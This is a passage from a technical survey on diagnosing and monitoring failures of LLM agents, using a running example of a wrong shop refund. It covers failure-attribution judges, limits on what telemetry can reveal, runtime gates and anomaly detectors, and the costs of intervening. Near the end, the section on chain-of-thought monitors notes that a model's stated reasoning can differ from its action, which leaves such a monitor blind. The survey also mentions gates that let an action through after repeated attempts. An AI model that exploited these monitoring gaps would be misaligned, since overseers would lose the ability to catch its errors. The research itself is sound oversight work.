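Judges also score lower when they define the cause differently from the annotators. When Naagarajan and Streif told a Mistral judge that the label for an abandoned task marks the point where the agent gave up, its accuracy rose from 41% to 85% on one set and from 5% to 31% on another. The model was the same, so its earlier low scores were largely due to the difference in definitions. Barke and colleagues found a similar mismatch in Who&When, where the labelled mistake in one run was a step from which the agents later recovered.

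Naagarajan and Streif propose correcting published scores in four steps:

1. Score three rules that always name the first, middle or last step, along with random guessing.
2. Choose the best of the three rules on half of the runs and measure its accuracy on the other half, repeating this over many random splits.
3. Subtract that accuracy from the method's accuracy, and test whether the difference could be due to chance.
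4. If several methods are under comparison, apply a stricter test, because some would pass by luck.

They applied a version of this to ten published results on Who&When. RAFFLES evaluates and revises a judge's reasoning in rounds, and AgenTracer is a model trained to trace failures. CORRECT looks up descriptions of similar past errors, and CHIEF is the method from *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*.

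| Method | Runs | Reported accuracy | Best position rule | Gain in points | Clear advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAFFLES | Short | 51.6% | 15.9% | 35.7 | Yes |
| AgenTracer, given the correct answer | Short | 42.9% | 15.9% | 27.0 | Yes |
| CORRECT | Short | 38.1% | 15.9% | 22.2 | Yes |
| AgenTracer, without the answer | Short | 37.3% | 15.9% | 21.4 | Yes |
| Best original Who&When method | Short | 25.4% | 15.9% | 9.5 | No |
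| CHIEF | Long | 29.3% | 12.1% | 17.2 | Yes |
| RAFFLES | Long | 27.6% | 12.1% | 15.5 | Yes |
| AgenTracer | Long | 20.7% | 12.1% | 8.6 | No |
| CORRECT | Long | 17.2% | 12.1% | 5.1 | No |
| Best original Who&When method | Long | 8.6% | 12.1% | −3.4 | No |

Six of the ten results keep a clear advantage after the correction, so some methods find mistakes by reading the run. The size of the advantage depends on which rules the correction includes. Always naming the second step is right in 26.0% of the short runs, slightly better than the best original Who&When method.

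Most of the 2026 results still beat the tougher baseline of always naming the best fixed position. On the short runs, the five models that Zheng and colleagues prompted scored 43% to 52%, and SOAP scored 47.6%. Grafting scored 30.2% with Qwen 7B, which is much closer to the baseline. On the long runs, the five models scored 25% to 39%, compared with 13.4% for the baseline. That test had only 28 long runs, so the lowest score amounts to seven correct answers, when the baseline would be expected to get about four.

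Position is only one of the cues that can inflate a score. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that on each benchmark it examined, a predictor that never compared one step with another could match or beat GPT-4.1. It recommends also measuring a judge's accuracy on only the runs that such a predictor gets wrong. For example, if always naming the last step is right in 88 of 100 runs, a judge that gets 90 right might be relying on the same rule, and its answers on the other 12 runs would help show whether it is.

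## What a record must contain for a diagnosis to be possible

A judge can blame the wrong step for a failure because it misread the trace or because the trace lacks the evidence needed to identify the right one. A trace may contain enough evidence to distinguish a failed run from a good one, but not enough to diagnose the failure, which requires distinguishing one possible cause from another.

Suppose the shop's scaffold logs only whether each step succeeded, and a nightly program compares the refunds paid with the refunds customers requested. The table gives the logs of a good run and two failures. In one failure, the lookup service attached number 4471 to the customer's item. In the other, the lookup was correct but the model chose the wrong order.

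| Log entry | Good run | Wrong lookup | Wrong decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order lookup | Success | Success | Success |
| Refund request | Success | Success | Success |
| Closing message | Sent | Sent | Sent |
| Nightly comparison | Match | Mismatch | Mismatch |

The nightly comparison is enough to detect both failures. But the two failed runs have identical logs, so a developer who has only the logs can't tell whether to repair the lookup service or the agent.

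### The accuracy ceiling

If two cases produce the same log, no method that reads only the log can tell them apart.

The limit can be calculated. Let *P*(*o*, *v*) be the probability that a failed run has origin *o* and leaves the visible record *v*. A method that answers *g*(*v*) whenever it receives record *v* is right with a probability equal to the sum of *P*(*g*(*v*), *v*) over all records. It does best by naming the likeliest origin for each record, so:

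highest possible accuracy = Σ*ᵥ* max*ₒ* *P*(*o*, *v*)

Suppose every failure in the shop leaves the same record, and wrong lookups and wrong decisions each cause half of the failures. Then *P*(*o*, *v*) is 0.5 for each origin and the ceiling is 50%, so neither an expert nor a language model can do better than random guessing. If wrong lookups cause 80% of the failures, the ceiling rises to 80%, but a method can reach it only by blaming the lookup every time. That might help a developer decide what to inspect first, but it would miss every wrong decision.

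Suppose the two causes are equally common and the scaffold saves the list of orders that the lookup returned, but only for 60% of the runs with each cause. The list reveals the cause in those runs, so they can all be diagnosed correctly. In the other 40%, the causes still look alike and the best guess is right half the time, which adds 20% of all runs. Diagnostic accuracy therefore can't exceed 80%.

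Deleting a field from the record can never raise this ceiling, but it can help a judge that scores well below it if the field was distracting.

The developer can also look for evidence outside the record. If she queries the lookup service again and it still returns 4471 for the customer's item, she has found the fault. A correct response would be less conclusive, because the service may have failed only once.

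### Diagnosability

The shop's log lacks a property that control engineers call diagnosability. Meera Sampath and four colleagues defined it in 1995 for discrete-event systems, which engineers describe as sequences of events, such as a valve opening or a pump starting. Sensors register some events and miss others, including the faults themselves. A system is diagnosable if, within a limited number of events after any fault, every sequence that fits the sensor readings includes that type of fault.

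A flow meter, for example, reads zero whether a valve is stuck shut or the pump has stopped. A pressure gauge between the pump and the valve shows which has happened, because a working pump still builds up pressure behind a closed valve.

The shop's log fails this test no matter how long the developer waits. Repeated mismatches might make a defective lookup service seem more likely, but a model can also make the same mistake repeatedly, and the definition requires certainty.

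Engineers can test a machine for diagnosability before they build it if they have a model of all the events it can produce. Nobody has such a model of a language model's behaviour, so a developer can't prove in advance that a record will distinguish between all possible causes of failure. Proving that a record is inadequate is much easier, since it takes only two runs whose failures have different causes but leave the same record.

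In *Active Diagnosis of Discrete-Event Systems* (1998), Sampath, Lafortune and Teneketzis observed that engineers often designed a system without considering whether its faults could be diagnosed, and developed the controller separately from the diagnostic component. They proposed designing the two together. An agent's developer can do something similar by listing the likely causes of failure and checking that each would leave a different record.

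### Faults with a known origin

Zhu and Pu (2026), in *TelemetrySuffBench*, tested how well language models locate faults from different versions of the same record. (Telemetry is the data that software emits about its own operation.) Their runs update a ticket, a document or an order and then check the result. With the order numbers from the refund example, a fault would develop like this:

1. A registry lists two valid references, A for order 4417 and B for order 4471. The task requires A.
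2. One component, such as the planner, selects B. Nothing fails, because B is a valid reference.
3. Several steps later, the software looks up B and gets 4471.
4. The update succeeds on order 4471.
5. A final check compares the result with the task and reports a mismatch.

The researchers inserted the wrong reference themselves, so they knew exactly where each fault began and didn't need annotators to judge it. They built 108 pairs of faulty runs. The two runs in each pair had the same task and final symptom, but the fault began in different components. Across all the pairs, the fault began in each of nine components in 24 runs. Another 96 runs had no fault.

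Five models then read each run in six versions, called views. One view imitates OpenTelemetry, a vendor-neutral standard for recording what software does, and another imitates OpenInference, which extends OpenTelemetry for AI applications. The table gives the range of scores across the five models.

| View | What it keeps | Detection F1 | Correct origin step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Everything except the answer | 99.3–100% | 33.8–97.2% |
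| Content-redacted | Names, types, statuses and links between steps, with the content blanked out | 78.9–100% | 0.5% at most |
| Metadata | Names, types, statuses, links, and tool names and arguments | 99.5–100% | 0.5% at most |
| Structural | Order, types, statuses and links | 82.7–100% | 0% |
| OpenTelemetry-compatible | Generic fields for identity, tools, observations, status and links | 99.5–100% | 0.5% at most |
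| OpenInference-compatible | The same generic fields | 99.5–100% | 0.5% at most |

With three of the restricted views, the models detected almost every fault but almost never found its origin. With the full view, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 each found the origin 97.2% of the time, while Qwen 3.7 Max found it 33.8% of the time.

Detection was easy here because every faulty run ended with a failed check. We can learn little from these scores about silent failures, where no such check exists. Flagging every run as faulty would have earned an F1 of about 82%. The lowest score in the structural view is barely above that, and the lowest in the content-redacted view is below it.

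### Why the models did worse than guessing

A judge that picked one of the nine components at random would be right 11% of the time, and would name the right step about as often if each component acted once. The models scored near zero because their errors were systematic. In the metadata and two compatible views, 97.9% to 99.0% of their answers named the update to the wrong record, where the damage became visible but where the fault never began.

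The judges named the right component about 11% of the time. A judge that always blamed the component that made the update would score about the same, because the failure originated in that component in one run out of nine.

The near-zero scores therefore reflect both a lack of evidence and a tendency to blame the most visible symptom, so they don't measure how much information the restricted views contained. In the refund run, a developer who followed these answers would inspect the payment request every time, even when the planner had chosen the wrong order several steps earlier.

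### Which fields the diagnosis depended on

Zhu and Pu also sorted the contents of the full record into seven groups and removed one group at a time. The table covers six of the groups. These tests used 144 of the faulty runs, so the scores for the full record differ slightly from those above.

| Removed from the full record | Correct origin step |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.3–100% |
| Decision content: which reference a component selected | 0% |
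| Provenance: what each reference stands for, and any retrieved documents | 9.0–66.0% |
| Links between steps | 56.2–100% |
| Tool inputs and changes of state | 81.2–100% |
| Expected and actual results of the final check | 39.6–99.3% |
| Final status and error text | 41.0–100% |

When the record lacked the decision content, the models blamed the step where the software looked up the reference (98.1% of answers). When it lacked provenance, a judge could see that the planner selected B but not that B meant 4471.

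The seventh group, identity, covers which component acted and the type of event. A short record with only decisions, provenance and the results of the final check scored between 5.6% and 61.8%. Adding identity raised that to between 86.1% and 100%, so a compact record with the right fields can be nearly as useful as a complete one. Four of the five models did at least as well when the record left out tool inputs and state changes, which suggests that the extra detail sometimes interfered with diagnosis.

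The zero for decision content follows from how the researchers built the faults. The two runs in a pair differ only in which component selected the wrong reference, so deleting the selections makes their records identical, which the researchers confirmed for all 108 pairs. Accuracy therefore cannot exceed 50%, and the models scored below that because they named the wrong kind of step.

A smaller test used a different fault, in which one of five components accepted evidence that it should have questioned. GPT-5.6 Sol located 92% of these 25 faults with the full record and none without the decision content, although it still correctly judged 96.7% of runs as faulty or sound. Each reduced record was the same for all five possible origins, so the ceiling for locating the fault from it was 20%.

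Both tests place the fault in a component's decision, so they don't show that tool results matter less in general. If the lookup service returned the wrong order number, the tool result field would expose the fault.

### Admitting that the cause is unknown

When a record fits two possible origins of a failure, the useful answer is that the evidence can't show which is correct. Zhu and Pu tested whether models would say so. They took pairs of runs whose failures had different origins and removed fields until the records were identical. The instructions told the models to answer "insufficient evidence" if the record didn't support a single origin.

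None of the models named an origin when the records were very sparse, but most did at least some of the time when given identical records that still contained a lot of detail. The next table shows how often each model named an origin that the record couldn't support, first with the basic instructions and then when the prompt also required it to rule out other origins. The last two columns show how often each model declined to answer even though the record was enough to identify the origin.

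| Model | Unsupported answers, basic prompt | Unsupported answers, stricter prompt | Needless refusals, basic prompt | Needless refusals, stricter prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 12.5% | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.4% | 13.9% | 24.3% | 34.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 38.9% | 3.5% | 7.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The stricter prompt clearly helped Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the extra refusals cancelled out most of the benefit, so the share of all cases it handled correctly rose only from 74.7% to 75.7%. No prompt the researchers tried stopped DeepSeek or Qwen from naming an origin.

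A long, detailed log that lacks the field needed for a diagnosis may therefore mislead more than a bare one. Before relying on a judge's diagnoses, a developer could test the judge on a few pairs of runs like these to see whether it ever declines to answer.

### What telemetry standards can record

Zhu and Pu describe the two compatible views as conservative because the views keep only generic fields that map directly onto OpenTelemetry or OpenInference. The views' scores therefore shouldn't be used to judge either standard. Both views also contain the same fields, so they count as a single test.

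Both standards can record much more. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* lists fields for the instructions and messages sent to a model, the model's output, the arguments and results of tool calls, retrieved documents, and the agent's name. Arize, the company that develops OpenInference, lists input messages, tool parameters and retrieved documents among its fields, along with an event category called "decision".

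However, most of this content is not recorded by default. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* says recording software should not capture instructions, user messages or model outputs unless the user opts in, because they are often large and may be sensitive. It cites storage costs, regulation and the need to limit access to customers' data. For production systems where these are a concern, it recommends storing the content separately, with its own access controls, and putting only a reference in the trace.

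The next table applies these defaults to possible causes of the wrong refund.

| Possible cause | What would reveal it | OpenTelemetry's default |
|---|---|---|
| The lookup service returned the wrong number | The result of the lookup | Off |
| The scaffold cut the customer's message from the prompt | The messages sent to the model | Off |
| The model received the right information but chose 4471 | The messages sent to the model and its output | Off |
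| The scaffold changed the number after the model wrote it | The model's output and the arguments of the refund call | Off |
| The refund tool's description was misleading | The description | Recommended where available |

With the default settings, four of the five causes could leave the same trace.

Even when a developer opts in to recording messages, OpenTelemetry allows the recording software to shorten them. If a stored prompt lacks a customer's order number, the developer has to know whether the scaffold removed it before the model read the prompt or the recording software removed it afterwards. For retrieved documents, the standard asks for at least an identifier and a relevance score, which may not be enough to reconstruct what the agent read if someone has since edited the document.

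The standard is also still changing. Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026) reports that version 1.42.0, in June 2026, moved all the conventions for generative AI to a separate repository. Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026) found that the repository was still marked "Development" on 21 August and had no official release. The conventions now define an event for planning, but this appears in a trace only if the agent's software emits it. Two agents that follow OpenTelemetry may therefore leave very different evidence.

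### Natural failures

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* tests the same question on failures that agents produced themselves, rather than on artificial faults like those in *TelemetrySuffBench*. Its dataset, TraceElephant, contains 220 failed runs by three systems: Magentic-One, the programming agent SWE-Agent, and Captain-Agent, which assembles a team of agents for each task. The trace of each run includes the inputs and outputs of every step, plus metadata such as the agents' prompts, tools and code.

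A record must include each component's input because different mistakes can produce the same output. Suppose a planner writes "refund order 4471". If its input contained the customer's message with the number 4417, the planner is probably at fault. If another component had already dropped the message, the planner never had the correct number. A log of only the outputs would be identical in both cases. Researchers examined the 184 failures in Who&When, whose logs omit these inputs, and concluded that developers couldn't reliably attribute at least 21% of them.

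They then measured the effect of missing fields by giving GPT-4o tools to browse each trace and removing parts of the record.

| Record | Correct component | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 66% | 30% |
| Without metadata | 57% | 23% |
| Without inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs alone | 54% | 17% |

Using the full trace instead of outputs alone raised step accuracy by 13 percentage points, or about 29 more correct answers among the 220 failures. The gain was similar when GPT-4o read the whole trace at once instead of browsing it, with accuracy rising from 16% to 28%. Inputs helped more than metadata, and missing fields lowered step accuracy more than component accuracy. A reader can often guess from an agent's role that it was responsible without knowing which of its actions was wrong.

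Even with the full trace, GPT-4o named the wrong step in 70% of failures. Newer models still have this problem. Zhu and Pu gave their five models 218 of the same failures, and the models named the right step in only 9.6% to 24.3% of them. With the content redacted, the models didn't name the right step in any of them. The best models had scored 97.2% on the constructed faults.

One reason for the gap is that the constructed faults are easy to verify once the relevant fields are available. A judge can compare each selected reference with the registry and find the first one that doesn't match the task. A natural failure may begin with a poor search plan or an unjustified assumption. No registry lists the correct plan, so the judge has to work out what a competent agent would have done with the information available at that point.

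The correct answers in TraceElephant are also less certain than those for the constructed faults, where the origin is wherever the researchers inserted the fault. Three annotators looked for the earliest point at which failure became inevitable, taking into account any later component meant to catch the mistake. If a planner chose order 4471 by mistake and a verifier approved it before payment, they would blame the verifier. Their agreement on the step was 0.64 before they discussed their disagreements, where 1 is perfect. A judge could therefore read a trace carefully and still choose a step that the annotators had considered and rejected.

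Finally, Zhu and Pu's "full" traces kept only 3,000 characters of each request to a model, with the middle cut out, so some of the evidence may have been missing. This could help explain why GPT-4o, an older model, scored higher in the original study, where it could open the complete input of any step. GPT-4o was also given the task's correct answer or test result in that study, and without it, its accuracy fell from 30% to 26%. The two studies differ in too many ways to tell how much the cuts mattered.

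Natural failures are even harder to diagnose when a mistake's effects become visible only much later. In Magentic-One's runs, accuracy was 52% when the decisive step fell in the last third and 8% when it fell in the first third. An early planning mistake may have no visible effect until the agents have tried several other approaches. Rahman and colleagues' judges had similar trouble and identified the first mistake in at most a third of failed software and command-line runs.

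A fuller record can make a correct diagnosis possible, but someone still has to work out which of the recorded decisions mattered. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, step accuracy rose only from 30.3% to 33.3% when the judge could test a suspected step by replay, which meant changing the step's input and checking whether the next three steps improved.

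## Recording and checking an agent's actions during the run

The shop has already paid the wrong refund by the time a developer reads the record of it. The scaffold can act sooner because every tool request passes through it before the tool runs. It can record the request, check it, refuse it, or restart the agent from an earlier point.

### Capturing each call

In the refund run, the scaffold could store the messages it sent to the model, the list of orders that came back, the request to refund 4471 and the payment system's success code. Storing these records doesn't by itself detect mistakes, but every later check and diagnosis depends on them. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Agent System Operations*, also recommend saving checkpoints, which are copies of the agent's memory and environment from which the scaffold can restart a run.

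The record includes only the calls that reach the recording code. *Real-Time Failure Detection for Coding Agents*, a guide for users of OpenAI's Codex coding agent, describes hooks, which are scripts that Codex runs after a tool call. Some of Codex's tools never trigger them. If the refund tool didn't trigger its hook, the payment would be missing from the record and any check attached to the hook would never run.

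### Checks before an action

The shop's payment system accepts a refund request for any real order. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, call such tools "policy-permissive" because they carry out any well-formed request, even one that company policy forbids. When GPT-4o-mini handled τ²-bench's airline tasks, 78% of its failures left the database in the wrong state without any tool reporting an error.

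Reddy and colleagues added four gates, which are short programs that compare a proposed call with the database and either allow it or reject it with a reason. One model's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with new random seeds produced almost the same gain. GPT-5.2's rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6% in a test that was run only once. Both models were tested on the same 50 tasks, so the results don't show how well the gates would work on new ones.

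A gate applies its rule consistently, but the rule may be wrong. The cancellation gate blocked 161 calls, all correctly, while only two of the 42 calls blocked by the baggage gate were real violations. Gates also add little when the tools already enforce the policy. On eight retail tasks with such tools, success fell slightly with gates added, from 62.5% to 57.8%, largely because a faulty gate rejected corrected requests.

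Some rules depend on the conversation, which is harder for a short program to interpret. *Think Before You Act* (2026) presents JevAct, which combines programs with a model that answers yes-or-no questions:

1. The agent proposes a call that would change data, and the scaffold holds it.
2. A program checks facts such as dates and amounts.
3. The model estimates the probability that the answer to each question is yes. An answer counts as no only if that probability is 5% or lower.
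4. If the call passes, the scaffold carries it out. Otherwise the scaffold discards it, and the agent tries again with feedback on the problem.

The scaffold asks the agent to revise at most twice, then carries out its next proposal unchecked. An agent that requested a refund for 4471 three times in a row would therefore succeed on the third attempt. A shop would do better to pass the case to a person instead.

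With GPT-4.1 as the agent, JevAct raised success on the airline tasks from 50% to 72%. The programs alone reached 68% and the questions alone 57%. A placebo that sent every data-changing call back once, without checking it, left success at 50%. These scores come from one attempt at each of 50 tasks. With gpt-oss-120b as the agent, a plain second look at every data-changing call helped as much as the full system, so the content of the checks mattered less.

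In a set of 101 incorrect calls, 42 violated none of JevAct's questions, because the questions encoded the airline's policy but not the customer's request. The wrong refund could likewise pass any question about ownership or eligibility, because order 4471 belongs to the customer and may be eligible for a refund. Only comparing the order number with the one she gave would catch the error. *AGENTRX* would check that constraint after the run, but checking it during the run can stop the payment.

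A check before the action mainly helps detect failures. It also helps a little with diagnosis, because it shows that the mismatch had appeared by the time of the refund request, but not whether the lookup service, the prompt or the model caused it.

### Checks of the result

After the payment, the scaffold could still detect the failure by looking up order 4417 and finding no refund, and it could then hold back the closing message. Running such checks after each step also helps with diagnosis, because the first check to fail narrows down where the run went wrong.

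Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, tested three checks that use no language model:

- Recalculate any total the agent states from the tool results it received.
- Confirm that the agent made every call the task requires.
- Compare each tool result with the forms that the tool can return.

The second check would catch an agent that promises a refund but never requests one. None of the three would catch the refund of 4471, because the call is of a required kind and its number is well-formed. Dubey notes that detecting a plausible but wrong value requires an outside reference. For example, if the lookup service attached the wrong number, the shop would need a second source for the order.

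Dubey wrote the first two checks after inspecting failures, then tested them unchanged on 120 new runs. Together they caught 93% of the failures and flagged none of the 64 good runs. The third check caught 46% of runs in which Dubey had corrupted the content a tool returned, and flagged none of 1,825 healthy runs. Nearly all its alarms came within one step of the problem, so they also pointed to the tool result that caused it.

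### Detectors that follow the run

An agent stuck in a loop may make a valid call at every step, so checking each call separately misses the loop. Other detectors instead track some measure of the whole run over time.

*ResonAct* (Chintada, Gantyat and colleagues, 2026) calculates such measures for systems of several agents. One is the share of calls that go to an agent already used in the run. If a coordinator calls a lookup agent four times and a refund agent once, three of the five calls are repeats, so the share is 0.6. A high value may indicate a loop, but some repeated calls are legitimate.

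ResonAct evaluates its measures at regular intervals, called cycles. Let *d*ₖ equal 1 if a warning condition holds in cycle *k* and 0 if it doesn't. ResonAct raises a signal only when the condition has held for *r* cycles in a row:

signal in cycle *k* = *d*ₖ × *d*ₖ₋₁ × … × *d*ₖ₋ᵣ₊₁

Suppose the condition for a signal is that more than half of recent calls to the lookup service have failed. The table gives invented values for three runs, along with the first cycle with a signal in each.

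| Run | Cycles 1 to 10 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 2 | *r* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, with brief glitches | 0 1 0 0 1 1 0 0 0 0 | 2 (false alarm) | 6 (false alarm) | None |
| Service fails from cycle 4 | 0 0 0 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Service fails on and off from cycle 4 | 0 0 0 1 1 0 1 1 0 1 | 4 | 5 | None |

Raising *r* from 1 to 3 removes the false alarms but delays the signal for the steady failure by two cycles and misses the intermittent failure. If each cycle of a healthy run had an independent 10% chance of meeting the condition, the chance of meeting it in three given cycles would be 0.1%. The actual protection against false alarms is weaker because ResonAct calculates many measures over the last 20 queries or 50 calls, so one brief problem can affect several cycles.

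ResonAct still raised many false alarms. In tests on sales workflows with the model Granite-8B, it flagged 69% of failed runs and 54% of healthy ones. Across all four tests, its false-alarm rate ranged from 42% to 73%. After an alarm, a language model reads the recent activity and suggests what went wrong and which agent or tool was involved. Chintada and colleagues describe the suggestion as an interpretation, not a definitive root cause.

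Dubey's monitor accumulates evidence differently. It learns from healthy runs to predict measurements of the next step, such as the tool used, the time taken and features of the text. The gap between prediction and reality is the step's surprise, *z*. The monitor keeps a running total, a method known as CUSUM (cumulative sum):

new total = max(0, old total + *z* − allowance)

Suppose the allowance is 0.5 and the alarm sounds at a total of 3. Five steps with a surprise of 1.2 each bring the total to 0.7, 1.4, 2.1, 2.8 and 3.5, so the alarm sounds at the fifth step, although no single step was very unusual. A step with low surprise lowers this total slightly but resets ResonAct's count to zero. CUSUM can therefore catch an intermittent fault that a rule based on consecutive cycles would miss.

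### The 71% figure

*Real-Time Failure Detection for Coding Agents* reports that Dubey's monitors detect 71% of agent failures with the false-alarm rate capped at 5%. That figure comes from a simulation with no language model, in which a program generated the telemetry. Dubey built a signature for each type of failure into the data and makes no claim about deployed agents based on the result. The next table compares the figure with results from real runs.

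| Method and data | Failures caught | Good runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor, simulated telemetry | 71% | 4.4% |
| Monitor, real runs | 54% | 17% |
| Recalculated totals, same real runs | 60% | 0% |
| Totals and required calls, same real runs | 96% | 0% |

The checks had an advantage on these real runs because Dubey wrote them after inspecting failures from the same set. On the 120 new runs, recalculating totals alone caught 54% but still raised no false alarms.

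The monitor also has to be calibrated for each agent. When calibrated on runs by Qwen 2.5, it flagged 75% of healthy runs by Llama 3.1 and had an AUROC of 0.53. Recalibrating it on Llama's runs raised the AUROC to 0.885. A team that switched its agent to a new model would have to collect healthy runs again before it could trust the alarms.

### How early a warning can come

Signs of failure often appear late. In *When Evidence is Sparse*, Baidya, Liang and colleagues (2026) had three language models rate how relevant each turn of a failed run was to the failure. Only about 5% to 11% of turns were highly relevant. In customer support, the first highly relevant turn came 73% of the way through the run on average, and the averages for the other four datasets ranged from 59% to 84%. A detector that warns much earlier has to rely on weak evidence.

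Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PrefixGuard*, trained a detector on runs labelled only as successes or failures. With a target false-alarm rate of 10%, it caught between 56% and 93% of failures, depending on the benchmark. Training it to predict further ahead produced earlier warnings, but it then caught fewer failures on some benchmarks.

PrefixGuard also helps with diagnosis by reducing each run to a path through a small set of states. In one pair of telecom runs, the paths began alike and then split. The failed run triggered its first alert at step 13 of 20. Its agent kept repeating repairs without changing the phone's network mode, while the successful agent changed it. Developers can use the paths to see where to compare the two runs, but the difference between the runs is only a possible cause of the failure until a replay confirms it.

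None of these detectors is likely to help with the refund run, because its few calls all succeed, nothing repeats, and the payment goes out as soon as the agent requests it.

### Naming and locating a fault from telemetry

Runtime records can also help identify faults in the systems around an agent. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Agentic Executions Fail*, tested how well language models do this. They planted ten types of fault in five multi-agent systems, including slow tools, corrupted tool results and misdirected requests. The test set had 250 traces with faults and 25 without. The models had to name the type of fault and locate the responsible component, and the researchers scored each task separately. The table covers three of the five models.

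| Model | Correct fault type | Correct component | Both correct | Fault-free runs recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.6% | 23% | 8% | 4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 17.2% | 27% | 15% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 24.8% | 31% | 22% | 88% |

Random guessing would name the right type about 9% of the time. A model that called every run fault-free would score 100% in the last column, so that column doesn't measure how well the models detect faults.

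Explicit errors were easy to identify. DeepSeek's top three answers included the right one for 24 of 25 failed tools and 23 of 25 timeouts. They included it for only 4 of 25 corrupted tool results, the category closest to a lookup that returns the wrong order number, and for 1 of 25 bypassed guardrails, where the record wrongly showed that a safety check had passed.

Zhang and colleagues then gave some models a fault-free run of the same task for comparison. This helped Qwen3-14B recognise slow tools and oversized results, but not corrupted results or bypassed guardrails. A live monitor would rarely have a matching fault-free run and would have only part of the trace. But the strongest models in *TelemetrySuffBench* located planted faults almost perfectly from a full record, so the low scores in Zhang's study partly reflect the models and faults tested.

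### Responding to an alarm

If an alarm is raised before the refund is sent, the scaffold can stop the run, which prevents the wrong payment but leaves the customer without her refund. It can also refer the refund to a supervisor, who needs to see the customer's message alongside the proposed order number to notice the mismatch. Or it can return the agent to a checkpoint and let it try again. Restoring a checkpoint after the refund is sent won't recover the money.

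An intervention can also ruin a run that would have succeeded. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) used a failure detector with an AUROC of 0.94 to trigger either a warning to the agent or a retry of its last action. On a question-answering benchmark, one model's success rate fell by about 26 percentage points even with the better form of retry. Another model's success rate was unchanged at best.

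Let *p* be the share of runs that would fail without intervention, *s* the share of those that it rescues, and *d* the share of would-be successes that it ruins. The success rate changes by *ps* − (1 − *p*)*d*, so intervention helps only if:

*p* > *d* / (*s* + *d*)

Suppose 50 of 1,000 refund runs would fail, and an intervention rescues 60% of them but ruins 4% of the other 950. It saves 30 runs and spoils 38. The intervention would break even if 6.25% of runs were going to fail without it. Vasudev and colleagues found that intervening helped slightly on a household-robot benchmark where about 89% of runs failed, above the estimated break-even rate of 82%. This calculation gives every run equal weight, though, and a shop might accept several delayed refunds to prevent one large wrong payment.

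An agent's chance of recovering from a failure also depends on the instructions the scaffold gives it before a retry. Dubey returned 55 failed runs to the last step where the agent had gathered facts, and let each continue with different instructions. In a plain retry, with no new information, 16% recovered by chance. An instruction to check the work again raised this to 36%, and naming the failed check raised it to 45%. Supplying the details of the error, which often included the right answer, produced only 36%. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the improvement from naming the failed check over a plain retry remained statistically significant. The nine-point difference between naming the failed check and asking the agent to check its work again may be due to chance.

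### When diagnosis pays

Wang and colleagues added detection, localization and repair to an agent one at a time. They built 32 small tasks, including a refund task with two order records, and ran each three times. In 72 of the 96 runs they altered one decision, for example by having the agent select the other order. Each order update left a permanent audit record, so the agent could correct the final data but couldn't erase the record of a wrong update. A run passed only if the result was correct and the agent took no unsafe action.

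| Setting | Passed | Correct result | No unsafe action | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 25.0% | 25.0% | 50.0% | 8.00 |
| Repair after the run fails | 50.0% | 99.0% | 50.0% | 16.11 |
| Detection during the run added | 85.4% | 97.9% | 87.5% | 12.48 |
| Localization added | 87.5% | 100% | 87.5% | 11.24 |

All the settings recorded runs the same way, so the experiment can't show how much recording contributed. Repair after the run corrected nearly every result but prevented no unsafe actions. Detection during the run identified all 72 faulty runs, interrupted none of the 24 clean ones, and raised the number of runs that passed from 48 to 82.

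Localization then identified the exact faulty step in all 72 runs, but only two more runs passed (*p* = 0.50). This is weak evidence against localization because it had almost nothing left to improve. Of the 14 runs that still failed after detection, 12 had already taken an unsafe action. The other two had wrong results, and localization led to the repair of both. With only two runs changed, the test cannot give a *p*-value below 0.50.

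The 12 remaining failures involved irreversible actions that the agent took before the next check. Identifying the faulty step afterwards couldn't undo them, so an earlier check would help the shop more than a better diagnosis. Localization did shorten the average run by 1.24 steps, about a tenth. The planted faults were unusually easy to detect and locate, so the experiment doesn't show how much a less accurate diagnosis would help with natural failures.

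Diagnosis is more useful when the scaffold has to choose between a retry and another response. In Dubey's live tests, a retry fixed four of five runs in which the agent had drifted from its goal, but when a tool was broken, the retry fetched the same bad result. The scaffold should pass tool failures of this kind, such as a defective lookup service, to a person.

A correct diagnosis also helps later runs, because a check on the order number will keep blocking refunds until someone finds and repairs the defect in the lookup service.

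## Using the agent's reasoning, self-reports and internal states

Checking the order number can stop the wrong refund without showing why the agent requested it. The model itself may provide better evidence of the reason. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and any model can report on its work afterwards. Whoever runs the model can also record its activations, the values it computes internally.

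### What the reasoning can reveal

A model's chain of thought is the text it writes before it acts. A monitor, usually another language model, can read this text before the scaffold carries out the action, and a developer can read it later. The table gives invented examples of what the refund agent might have written before requesting the refund for 4471.

| What went wrong | Reasoning before the request |
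|---|---|
| The lookup service attached the wrong number | "The lookup lists her item under 4471, so I'll refund that order." |
| The scaffold cut the customer's message | "She wants a refund but gave no order number. I'll use the latest order." |
| The model misread the number | "She asked for a refund on order 4471." |
| The model wrote the wrong number in the request | "I'll refund order 4417." |

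The request to the payment system is the same in all four cases, so a developer could use the reasoning to work out what to repair. The reasoning could also help with detection, because in the second case it would alert a monitor before any money moved. But in the fourth case, a monitor that read only the reasoning would find nothing wrong. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) notes that a model can plan a safe response and then produce a harmful one, and that this needs a separate test.

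### How much more a monitor catches

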